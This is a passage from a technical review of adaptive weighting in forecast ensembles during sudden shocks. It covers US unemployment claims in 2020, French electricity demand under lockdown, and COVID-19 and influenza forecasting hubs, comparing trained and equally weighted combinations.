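The table compares PRISM with two other methods in blocks of three weeks. BSTS is a Bayesian time-series model that also uses search data, and TBATS is a form of exponential smoothing that uses only past claims. Their errors are relative to persistence. The last two columns give PRISM's error in claims and compare it with its 2017–19 level.

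| Weeks ending in 2020 | PRISM | BSTS | TBATS | PRISM error (claims) | Multiple of 2017–19 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March–4 April | 0.684 | 0.543 | 1.862 | 1,616,000 | 116 |
| 11–25 April | 0.257 | 0.838 | 0.432 | 240,000 | 17 |
| 2–16 May | 0.607 | 0.910 | 0.425 | 296,000 | 21 |
| 23 May–6 June | 0.538 | 0.749 | 1.497 | 125,000 | 9.0 |
| 13–27 June | 0.574 | 1.009 | 4.496 | 34,000 | 2.5 |
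| 4–18 July | 0.629 | 1.327 | 1.817 | 66,000 | 4.8 |

Search data seem to have helped a great deal at the start. Both models that used them beat persistence in the first block, while TBATS did much worse than persistence. In the first week, the search data could only have helped through weights from before the pandemic, because the latest claims figure was for the week before the jump. People who lose their jobs look up how to claim benefits, and that link held in March 2020. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of searches, because the models also differ in how they treat past claims.

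PRISM's recovery time depends on how its error is measured. Measured in claims, the error stayed above twice its 2017–19 level in every block, so by that measure PRISM had not recovered after 18 weeks. But claims were still far more erratic than before, which made every forecast less accurate. The ratio of PRISM's error to that of a persistence forecast was 0.497 in 2017–19. It was lower than that in the second block, four to six weeks after the shock, and then settled at 0.54 to 0.63, somewhat worse than normal.

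Yi and colleagues attribute PRISM's improvement from April onward to its adaptation to the "new regime". Level correction must have contributed too, because TBATS, which has no external signal to reweight, went from far worse than persistence to less than half of persistence's error in the same few weeks. As with ARGO, measuring how much the new weights added would require comparing PRISM with a copy whose weights were frozen.

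Google's scaling of its data creates another difficulty in a shock like this. Google scales each download so that its highest week is 100, and rounds all other weeks to whole numbers. If searches in March were ten times their previous record, a new download would put all earlier weeks between 0 and 10, and rounding would remove much of the variation from which the model had learned its weights.

In normal times, PRISM did not benefit from discounting past data faster than its chosen factor of 0.985. From 2007 to 2016, its error relative to persistence was 0.493 with that factor, 0.540 with a factor of 0.95, and 0.515 with no discounting inside the window. Shortening the window from three years to two also raised the error from 0.493 to 0.540. These years include the financial crisis, so they were not uniformly calm.

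The benefit of search data also shrank at longer horizons. In 2017–19, adding it to PRISM reduced the error by 10% for the current week but by only 2% three weeks ahead. From April to July 2020, PRISM's forecasts three weeks ahead were no better than persistence. A poorly chosen signal could also make forecasts much worse. One benchmark, an autoregression with the single search term "jobs", had five times the error of persistence one week ahead.

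### Better use of past data

A better model of the target's own past can provide some of the same benefit as an external signal. McDonald and colleagues found that external signals improved forecasts less clearly for whole states than for hospital regions. State totals are less noisy, so the autoregression was already more accurate. They suggest that the signals helped in small regions partly by averaging out noise, which becomes less valuable as the data improve.

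Even a signal with an obvious link to the target may add little. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* examined whether recent case counts improved forecasts of hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Cases rose and fell only slightly before admissions did, and no model that used recent cases was consistently more accurate than one based on past admissions.

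*Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the most accurate model in CDC's 2023–24 flu forecasting challenge, used external data to learn what flu seasons look like rather than to track the current one. It forecast hospital admissions for flu, a series with only one season of typical data. Ray and colleagues added two older series, one on doctor visits and one on admissions at selected hospitals, but only up to the start of the season. They attribute the model's success mainly to training on several series and many locations at once.

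Flusion needed a fast signal less than the flu models of 2009 did, because the admissions figures came out each Wednesday and covered the week up to the previous Saturday. But its results provide little evidence about shocks, because the researchers trained it without data from the 2009 pandemic or the two COVID-19 seasons with little flu.

External signals can also disappear. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, avoided them because their relation to an epidemic can change during an outbreak, and because data providers discontinued many of them, such as mobility estimates, in early 2022. They instead corrected forecasts for the fact that epidemics run out of people to infect:

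corrected forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × sum of forecast cases or admissions)

The larger the predicted wave, the more the formula reduces it. The forecaster chooses the value of θ that would have worked best on past forecasts. For COVID-19 admissions, the adjustment reduced the error of three simple models by 8% to 13% overall, and by 19% to 23% during the first Omicron wave in early 2022.

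The correction is a learned parameter, θ. In a simulated epidemic, its best value stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the correction did nothing during the first rise. It can stop a forecast from overshooting a peak but cannot detect an outbreak before it appears in the official figures.

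## Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown in France

France's first lockdown, in March 2020, cut electricity demand by about 10% within days. This sudden drop in the forecast quantity was the reverse of a target surge. Fast reweighting was much easier than in the flu studies because actual demand is known within a day and the government had announced the date of the lockdown. Obst and colleagues retrospectively tested twelve forecasts on the shock, some with fixed weights and some with changing ones, so their results show the effect of reweighting more directly than ARGO's do.

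### The fixed model and its adaptive versions

The basic forecast is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each predictor. Some effects, such as that of temperature, are curves. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity provider, uses GAMs as its lead forecasting tool. The model here uses demand one day and one week earlier, temperature, the day of the week and the time of year. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019, then kept the coefficients fixed.

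The history terms should have lowered the forecast as soon as demand fell. But the lockdown also changed how one day's demand relates to the next. Suppose a model has learned that demand is 10 gigawatts (GW) higher on Monday than on Sunday, but under lockdown the difference is only 2 GW. Its Monday forecasts will be 8 GW too high even though it starts from the correct figure for Sunday, and new observations alone can't correct this error.

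Obst and colleagues compared several ways to adapt the model:

- An ARIMA model, which forecasts a series from its own past, predicts the GAM's next error from its recent ones. The GAM's own weights stay the same.
- A Kalman filter keeps the shape of each effect but changes the constant and a multiplier on each effect. In one version, the forecaster also raises the drift at the start of the lockdown.
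- Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and moves all of them part of the way towards the values that best fit the new data.

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, write the idea behind the Kalman version as

demand = *h*₀(*t*) + Σ [1 + *h*ⱼ(*t*)] × effect *j* + noise

Changing *h*₀ shifts the whole forecast up or down, and changing *h*ⱼ reweights one effect. During the lockdown, fine-tuning changed almost nothing except the weights on past demand. In the 8 pm model, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for weekends.

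### Borrowing from Italy and from Saturdays

These versions can learn about the lockdown only from French lockdown data. To improve the forecast from the first day, Obst and colleagues used Italy, where the lockdown had started a week earlier. They fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand from 28 February onwards and transferred the change in its coefficients:

French coefficients = old French coefficients + ρ × change in Italian coefficients

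The factor ρ is the ratio of French to Italian demand. This method transfers new weights, whereas donor-based adjustment adds a single amount to the forecast.

They also added a model that treated every day as a Saturday, because daily demand under lockdown had come to follow the Saturday pattern.

### How ML-Poly sets the weights

Obst and colleagues combined the twelve forecasts with ML-Poly, a rule from *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014). For each forecast *k*, ML-Poly keeps a running total *R*ₖ of the combination's regret towards that forecast. The weights are shares that add up to one:

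share of forecast *k* ∝ ηₖ × max(*R*ₖ, 0)

A forecast with a negative total gets no weight. The learning rate ηₖ needs no tuning. For losses between 0 and 1, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) gives it as 1/(1 + the sum of squared past differences between the forecast's loss and the combination's).

With squared error, the most obvious score for one round is the combination's loss minus the forecast's loss. A different version, which Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) set out in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, uses

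score = 2 × (combination − actual) × (combination − forecast *k*)

This score is positive if more weight on the forecast would have moved the combination towards the actual value. A forecast can therefore gain weight even if it is less accurate than the others. Suppose actual demand is 50 GW and the equal average of the fixed model and the Kalman version gives a combined forecast of 52.5 GW.

| Model | Forecast (GW) | Error | Score from difference in losses | Score from formula |
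|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 53 | +3 | −2.75 | −2.5 |
| Kalman | 52 | +2 | +2.25 | +2.5 |
| Saturday | 46 | −4 | −9.75 | +32.5 |

The Saturday model has the largest error but by far the highest score from the formula, because its forecast is too low when the combination is too high. If all totals start at zero and the learning rates are equal, the Saturday model gets 93% of the weight in the next round. The combination then falls to 46.4 GW, which is too low, so the other two models gain weight. If the forecasts and demand stay the same, the combination in the following round is 50.9 GW. The totals are usually larger after a long record, so a single day changes the weights less.

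### Errors before, during and after the shock

The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the forecast error as a percentage of demand. The Kalman filter shown lets its coefficients drift at all times. Before the lockdown, its two versions were identical.

| Forecast | 1 September–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
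| GAM with ARIMA error correction | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian model | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Saturday model | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| ML-Poly without Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| ML-Poly, all twelve | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

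These results nearly provide the comparison with frozen weights that is missing for ARGO. The fixed GAM received new demand figures every day, but its error in the second period was still more than twice what it had been earlier. Correcting the model for recent errors reduced its error by 11% in the first month and 15% afterwards, while the Kalman filter with a break reduced it by 43% and 48%. Reweighting therefore reduced the error much more than level correction did here, although some of the filter's gain came from shifting the level, since it could also move the constant. The comparison is also inexact because the fixed model's weights dated from August 2019 rather than from just before the lockdown.

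Adapting did not visibly reduce accuracy before the lockdown. In that period, the drifting Kalman filter was more accurate than the fixed GAM, and ML-Poly was nearly as accurate as the filter. A Kalman filter with no drift, however, barely adapted to the lockdown. Its error in the first month was 4.81%, because years of earlier data outweighed a few weeks of lockdown data. Raising the drift once, when the lockdown began, cut this error to 2.79%.

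Whether the combined forecast recovered depends on the error measure. From mid-April, its percentage error was still 16% above its pre-lockdown level. Its root mean squared error rose from 1,005 megawatts (MW) before the lockdown to 1,636 MW, then fell to 766 MW from mid-April, 24% below the pre-lockdown level. Lower demand in spring probably explains part of the difference between the two measures. Obst and colleagues report averages for whole periods, so the recovery can't be dated to a particular day.

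### The first two days and the movement of weight

On 16 and 17 March, the fixed GAM had a root mean squared error of 3,005 MW. The Kalman filter with a break, the fastest reweighting on French data, had an error only 11% lower, at 2,674 MW, because it had hardly any lockdown data to learn from. The Italian model's error was 1,984 MW, 34% lower than the fixed GAM's and about three times the reduction the Kalman filter achieved.

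The combination immediately gave the Saturday model a large share of the weight, and the Italian model also became important. As French data accumulated, the Kalman and fine-tuned models became more competitive and the weight moved to them. This shift was right because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month, and from mid-April the Italian model's error was almost twice that of the fixed GAM.

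The Saturday model was the least accurate of the twelve in the first month, but including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Almost all the other models forecast too high, so no average of them could remove the error they shared. Without the Saturday model, the combination did worse than the best single model, the Kalman filter with a break. From mid-April, when the other models' shared bias was smaller, including the Saturday model raised the error slightly.

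### What the analysts supplied

ML-Poly was only partly responsible for this recovery. Obst and colleagues added six of the twelve forecasts to the combination only when the lockdown began, and gave each new forecast a starting weight of one twelfth. This moved half of the total weight to the new forecasts before ML-Poly had used any demand data from the lockdown.

The analysts also chose to reset the Kalman filter on 16 March, although the lockdown officially began at midday on the 17th, because demand had already changed. Without any reset, the filter's error in the first month was 3.66% instead of 2.73%.

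Hindsight may also have helped with the choice of models. Obst and colleagues justify the Saturday model by citing demand during the lockdown and an earlier study that treated lockdown days as non-working days. A forecaster on the first morning would have had to guess this pattern, perhaps from Italy, where demand had changed in the same way. The replay also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes all the errors smaller than they would have been in practice. In real time, EDF's GAM forecasts had errors of around 5% in the first few weeks, and experts had to correct them by hand.

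### A replay without the lockdown date

In 2026, Wang and colleagues replayed the same lockdown with a method that is given neither the lockdown's date nor a model designed for it. They trained seven forecasting models on daily demand from 2012 to 2018. Their system, MELO, regresses demand on the seven forecasts and a constant, discounting older data exponentially. It runs 16 such regressions, 15 with forgetting factors between 0.95 and 0.9998 and one without discounting, and ML-Poly combines their forecasts with the original seven. The table gives root mean squared errors in MW for one-day-ahead forecasts. TabICL is a large pretrained model that learns from a table of past examples, and the researchers updated those examples every day.

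| Method | January 2019–16 March 2020 | Lockdown, to 11 May | To January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Poly, seven original forecasts | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| ML-Poly, 16 regressions only | 654 | 1,074 | 584 |
| MELO (all 23) | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |
| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL with policy index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |

ML-Poly alone was not enough to correct the original forecasts. Its weights are never negative and add up to one, so the combination can't be lower than the lowest forecast. The regressions have no such limit, and their constant also lets them shift the level. They cut the error during the lockdown by more than half, and in MELO they also cut the error before the lockdown by 10%. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to build a Saturday model if the pool already contains regressions that can correct a shared bias.

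The best single regression had a memory of about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and more than 3,000 days afterwards, where memory is 1/(1 − λ) days and λ is the regression's forgetting factor. Nobody could have known these values in advance, but ML-Poly moved weight to the faster regressions (those with memories under 100 days) when the lockdown began.

MELO's error during the eight weeks of lockdown was still 74% higher than before, so on average it had not recovered over that period. Wang and colleagues chose its settings using data from 2018, but designed the method with this kind of shock in mind. On two other datasets, where the original forecasts made nearly identical errors, the gain was below 0.5%.

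An external signal was almost as effective as fast reweighting. Adding an index of government COVID-19 restrictions cut TabICL's lockdown error by 62% but made little difference in the other periods. The index probably helped the model distinguish lockdown days from ordinary ones and so learn from the right examples. Including this forecast in MELO's pool and regressions reduced MELO's overall error by a further 8%, from 656 to 602 MW.

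### The post-lockdown competition of early 2021

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams made forecasts before they could see the outcomes. They forecast a city's hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days in January and February 2021. The organisers did not name the city and released the data one day at a time. Twenty teams finished, and only nine were clearly better than a benchmark that repeated demand from the most recent similar day.

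Three of the top four entries combined many models and adjusted their weights according to recent performance. Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists mean absolute errors of 10.84, 11.85 and 11.89 MW for the top three, about 1% of the city's average demand. The winners' lead over the other teams was statistically significant, but the difference between second and third place was not.

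De Vilmarest and Goude, two of the researchers from the French lockdown study, won the competition. Their paper, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), again combined adaptive models with ML-Poly. In the simplified version they published, the combination had an error of 10.9 MW, about 3% less than the 11.2 MW of the best of its 28 models. Changing the coefficients inside the models improved accuracy much more. The table gives errors in MW, all after a correction based on the last 24 available hours. The fixed models were trained on data to the end of 2019, and the Kalman filter has a constant, large drift.

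| Model | Fixed, January–February 2020 | Fixed, competition | Kalman filter, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The autoregression, which used only past demand, was the least accurate of the four models before the pandemic. A year later, it was the most accurate of the four when their coefficients were kept fixed. Reweighting barely improved it, probably because new observations had already corrected most of the error in its level. But reweighting halved the error of the linear regression, which also used the weather and the calendar.

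Human judgment did not improve on the automatic rule. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude repeatedly changed which models they combined and how, and on one day they relied entirely on the previous week's best model. Their official error was 10.84 MW, and it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first strategy.

*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes the third-placed entry, which used a form of exponential weighting that sets its own learning rates. In an example for one forecast day, combining five models reduced the error by about 10% compared with the best single model. This figure is probably too high, because Ziel chose the five models using the same validation data. The models' training data ranged from about three months to three years. On the day shown, one model tended to forecast too low and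 another too high, so their errors partly cancelled, as in the French lockdown.

The competition took place ten months after the spring lockdowns, so it tested adaptation to changed conditions rather than recovery in the first days. In calmer periods, the gain from updating the weights can disappear. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) combined French demand forecasts based on three different weather forecasts. In 2024, the error was 957 MW with equal weights and 958 MW with continuously updated weights, compared with 1,000 MW for the best single forecast. In 2023, the updated weights were less than 1% better than equal weights.

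### Mobility and mobile-phone data

Mobility data could reveal a change in working life before its full effect on demand is clear. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) tested this idea in a third replay of the French lockdown. It used random forests, retrained daily, to correct GAM forecasts. The forests took Google's mobility data and the index of government restrictions as inputs. The mobility data arrive almost a week late, so the forests used earlier values. The best combination of regional and national forecasts had an error of 2.08% from 16 March to 11 May, compared with 4.82% for the fixed GAM.

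However, there was almost no past data for learning the signals' weights, because the mobility data began only in February 2020. The signals became more important to the forests as the lockdown went on. Forests trained on all regions together identified the useful signals sooner than those trained on national demand alone. In the US unemployment forecasts, by contrast, search data already had useful weights when the shock came. Much of the French improvement may also have come from the daily retraining and the regional data, since selecting among the predictors made little difference to accuracy.

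Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, isolated the value of an external signal during the energy crisis of 2022–23. High prices and a government campaign to save energy helped cut French demand to 10.6% below the level expected from temperature and season. The mobile operator Orange supplied counts of people in each area, which the researchers used to build a work index based on people who repeatedly visited an area by day without staying overnight. The table gives root mean squared errors in GW for forecasts from September 2022 to February 2023.

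| Forecast | Without phone data | With phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 2.3 | 2.17 |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 2.1 | 1.72 |
| Kalman filter with drift | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| Combination of forecasts | 1.4 | 1.16 |

Without phone data, letting the weights drift cut the error of the generalized additive model (GAM) by about 39%. Adding phone data to the GAM without reweighting cut its error by only 6%, while adding it to the combination of adaptive forecasts improved that combination by about 15%. Phone data therefore helped more when the model could change its weights, though reweighting reduced the error more than phone data did.

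These figures are averages over six months, and demand fell over about five weeks, so they don't measure recovery from a sudden break. Orange's data covered only July to February of each year, so they couldn't be used to test forecasts during the spring 2020 lockdown. In practice, the data would also take a few days to prepare. Doumèche and colleagues left the effect of that delay to later work, but it might reduce the gain below 15% for a forecaster who needs tomorrow's demand today.

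## Live pandemic ensembles and the case for equal weights

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them into an ensemble, which the CDC used for its official forecasts. Here, a weight is the share that a team's finished forecast has in the ensemble. Teams submitted each forecast before the outcome occurred, so hindsight could not shape them as it could in the replays of the French lockdown.

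Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe how the Hub chose its method. They call an ensemble "trained" if it selects or weights forecasters by past performance. The ensembles forecast each state's weekly deaths and, from July 2020, weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead.

The first problem was extreme forecasts, which came from software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. If nine teams forecast 100 deaths and one forecasts 10,000, the mean is 1,090 and the median is 100. The Hub switched from an equally weighted mean to an equally weighted median in July 2020. The second problem was that some forecasters moved between the best and the worst within a few weeks, so past performance was a poor basis for weights.

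### The weighted interval score

Each team submitted a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. There were seven quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises each quantile for its distance from the outcome and averages the penalties. For a quantile *q* with probability τ and an outcome *y*, the penalty is

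2τ × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*

2(1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if it is at or below *q*

Suppose a team's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are 80, 100 and 130 cases. If 150 cases occur, the penalties are 35, 50 and 30, and the score is their average, 38.3, where lower is better. A team that put all three quantiles at 100 would score 50, the same as its absolute error. If 100 cases occur, the first team scores 8.3 and the second scores 0. A wide range therefore raises the score a little when the central forecast is right and lowers it by more when the central forecast is badly wrong.

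The score is in the units of the data, so an average over states and weeks depends mostly on large states and on weeks near a peak. Teams also skipped some weeks and places. To compare them fairly, Ray and colleagues scored each pair of teams on the forecasts both had made, then scaled the results so that a persistence forecast had a relative WIS of 1.

### From scores to weights

The Hub's trained ensemble used a form of exponential weighting:

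weight of forecaster *m* ∝ exp(−θ × relative WIS of forecaster *m*)

Every week, the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best score over the training window. A θ of zero gives equal weights. Suppose one of ten forecasters has a relative WIS of 0.6 and the other nine each have 0.9. The better forecaster's weight is 10% if θ is 0, 30% if θ is 4.5, and 69% if θ is 10.

In the main version, the ensemble was the weighted median of the ten best forecasters of the previous 12 weeks. A strict weighted median is the value at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach one half, so a forecaster with 69% of the weight would determine it alone. The Hub's software reduced this effect by interpolating between neighbouring forecasts.

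Ray and colleagues also tried windows of four weeks, eight weeks and the whole record. They saw perhaps a slight advantage for eight to 12 weeks, but no strong pattern. Separate weights for each horizon made forecasts slightly better one and two weeks ahead and slightly worse three and four weeks ahead. A four-week window contains only one week of forecasts old enough to be scored at the four-week horizon.

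The window also limits how fast the weights can change. A 12-week window contains 42 scored combinations of forecast date and horizon for each state. After conditions change, it takes seven weeks for forecasts made since the change to supply half of these combinations, or three weeks with a four-week window. Very large errors can shift the weights sooner because the scores are averages of absolute amounts.

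### Live results for cases and deaths

The Hub began running a weighted ensemble alongside its median on 1 February 2021, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. For the formal test, Ray and colleagues fixed their methods on 3 May 2021 and evaluated them on forecasts made until 14 March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. Each week's weights used only data available at the time. The table compares the trained median with the equally weighted median of all forecasters.

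| Test | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US development period, July 2020–April 2021 | Trained better | Trained better |
| US live evaluation, May 2021–March 2022 | Trained worse, by about 2,387 in mean WIS | Trained better |
| Forecasts made the week before a US peak, both periods | Trained better for the peak week, much worse for later weeks | About equal |
| European countries, May 2021–March 2022 | Trained worse | Trained worse |

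The trained ensemble did well on cases during development, but not afterwards. The later gap of 2,387 is large. For point forecasts, it would mean an extra error of 2,387 cases per state per week. For deaths, however, the trained median beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week.

Across 159 local peaks in cases and 146 in deaths, every ensemble tended to forecast too high after the peak, and training made this worse for cases. The paper doesn't report a separate average for the start of waves, but its plots of individual forecasts show that at most two forecasters anticipated each period of exponential growth in cases. An equally weighted median of a large pool cannot follow one or two members, so equal weights did not fix the slow response at the start of a wave.

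In Europe, missing forecasts were a likely cause of the poor result. About half of the teams covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best forecasters left some countries with very few.

### Weight that arrived at the peak

For many months, the trained case ensemble did well by relying on a forecaster called LNQ-ens1. That team stopped contributing in June 2021, and much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only forecaster to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later had the worst score. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models that captured the rise of Omicron. In both waves, the ensemble raised the forecaster's weight just as its performance fell.

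An invented wave shows why this is so harmful. Cases start at 100, double each week for three weeks and then halve each week for two. One forecaster always predicts a doubling and several others always predict no change, so the equally weighted median is the no-change forecast. A fast rule starts with that median and then gives all the weight to whichever forecast did best in the previous week. A slow rule reacts to each result one week later than the fast rule.

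| Week | Actual cases | Growth forecast | No-change forecast | Error, equal weights | Error, fast rule | Error, slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | | | | 1,300 | 1,500 | 2,100 |

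The fast rule recovers completely after one week and reduces the error by a total of 600 cases before the peak, then increases it by 800 in the week after. More generally, suppose that following the recent leader reduces the error by *a* when the leader stays ahead and increases it by *b* when it does not. The rule then reduces the average error only if the leader stays ahead with a probability above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* averages 300 and *b* is 800, so the leader must stay ahead about 73% of the time. It did so in two of the three weeks (67%) when the fast rule followed the growth forecast.

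Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week after the outcomes were known, to see how well any weights could have done. For both cases and deaths, these ideal weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next. The trained weights changed more smoothly, partly because consecutive 12-week windows share most of their data. At the start of the Delta and Omicron waves, the ideal weights favoured the forecaster that predicted growth, then shifted away from it as the peak approached. A rule based on average performance over 12 weeks could not follow that shift.

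### Weights for deaths and a limit on each forecaster

The same method worked for deaths because some forecasters, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, stayed accurate for a long time. Cases rise and fall before deaths do, so recent cases serve as an external signal for deaths. The best death models used this signal and could often predict a change of direction. No similar signal was available for cases, and the forecasters with the best recent records were often just extending the current trend.

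The Hub adopted the trained median as its official method for deaths in November 2021, after the method had performed well in live tests. For cases and hospital admissions, the Hub's four-week ensemble was an equally weighted median from 15 November, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025). The Hub had already dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead from its main ensemble in September 2021 because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

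In January 2022 the Hub also began to limit the weight of any one forecaster in its trained ensembles to 30%. The researchers enforced the limit by ruling out values of θ that would exceed it, which made all the weights more equal. They had tested limits from 10% to 100% on past forecasts. For cases, limits of 20% to 30% greatly improved the average score, mostly in short periods near peaks. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more changed little because the weights rarely went that high. Because this test was retrospective, it is weaker evidence than the live evaluation. But the limit directly addresses the main failure, since a forecaster with 30% of the weight can't set a weighted median alone.

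### Adaptive weights for influenza

Flu seasons resemble one another more than pandemic waves do, and adaptive weights have a better record in forecasting them. McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, combined 21 models that forecast the rate of influenza-like illness (ILI) one to four weeks ahead. Their ensemble started each season with equal weights and updated them using only that season's results.

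The method, called stacking, chooses the weights under which the combined forecast would have given the observed outcomes the highest probability. It does so in repeated passes. If two equally weighted models gave the observed ILI rate probabilities of 20% and 5%, the first pass credits them with 80% and 20% of that outcome. Averaging the credits over all observations gives new weights for the next pass. The researchers then pull the result towards equal weights:

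final weight = (learned weight + ρ/*M*) / (1 + ρ)

*M* is the number of models. They set ρ to 0.08, the best value in the 2010–11 season, which they left out of the later tests. With 21 models, no weight can then fall below about 0.35%. Like fixed share, this keeps every model available in case it becomes useful. Unlike a conventional prior, the pull does not fade as data accumulate, because early ILI rates can be revised throughout the season. With almost no pull, nearly all the weight swung back and forth between models during 2017–18.

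Over the seven seasons from 2011–12 to 2017–18, the adaptive ensemble gave the outcomes significantly higher probabilities than equal weights did. The two performed about equally in 2012–13, when flu searches surged. The adaptive ensemble did about as well overall as fixed weights trained on earlier seasons, but took around ten weeks to catch up with them, by which time flu was typically near its peak. In one season, the model that finished with 46% of the weight had started with less than 5%. A forecaster can therefore learn useful weights within a season, but none of the seasons tested included a pandemic.

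Researchers at CDC and the University of Massachusetts have since applied the COVID-19 Hub's formula, with its 30% limit, to forecasts of flu hospital admissions. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared training windows of two, four and six weeks over three seasons. The table gives the WIS of each trained median divided by that of the equally weighted median, so the trained median did better where the value is below 1.

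| Season | National, 2 weeks | National, 4 weeks | National, 6 weeks | States, 2 weeks | States, 4 weeks | States, 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Training helped in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but the best training window changed. In 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed rapidly, the two-week window did best. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit volatile seasons because they shift weight sooner to models that capture the latest changes. The two-week median beat equal weights in all three seasons for states and territories, but did worse than equal weights in two of those seasons nationally.

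Weighted means carried a larger risk. In 2022–23 their national scores were 2.3 to 3.6 times that of the equally weighted median. But training does not always fail when an epidemic is growing. During the autumn rise a year later, a trained median with a six-week window came closer than equal weights to actual national admissions, as did a trained mean with a two-week window in early 2025.

A trained ensemble may not be ready in time, however. Different models enter each year, so the weights cannot carry over, and Frutos and colleagues waited for six weeks of forecasts before training any ensemble. In 2022–23, flu arrived so early that they could not compare all the methods before the peak. They suggest using the equally weighted median as the default, at least until one trained version proves consistently better.

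### Bandit-style weights on three COVID-19 waves

A multi-armed bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options, usually picking those that have done well but sometimes trying others. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) used three such algorithms to weight ten models of daily US cases, and tested the algorithms on the waves of summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and summer 2021. The models ranged from epidemic equations to simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones.

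For each wave, the researchers fitted the models to either a moving ten-day window or a growing one of 30 to 80 days, and forecast over two horizons. This gave 12 settings. The table compares two versions of EXP3, the most successful algorithm, with simpler methods. One version averages the models using the learned weights, and the other draws one model at random for each day, using the weights as probabilities.

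| Method | Mean WIS | Root mean squared error | Outcomes inside 95% range | Settings with lower WIS than equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, random draws | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% | 6 of 12 |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Weights inverse to WIS | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% | 6 of 12 |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% | 6 of 12 |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% | – |
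| Persistence | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% | 5 of 12 |

The best adaptive method had a 3.7% lower WIS than equal weights, but its root mean squared error was 3.6% higher. Its advantage came from wider ranges, which contained the outcome more often, rather than from better central forecasts. In the six settings with a ten-day window, where quick adaptation should matter most, a single model always had a lower WIS than every adaptive method. Exponential smoothing had the lowest WIS in five of these settings, and another single model had the lowest in the sixth.

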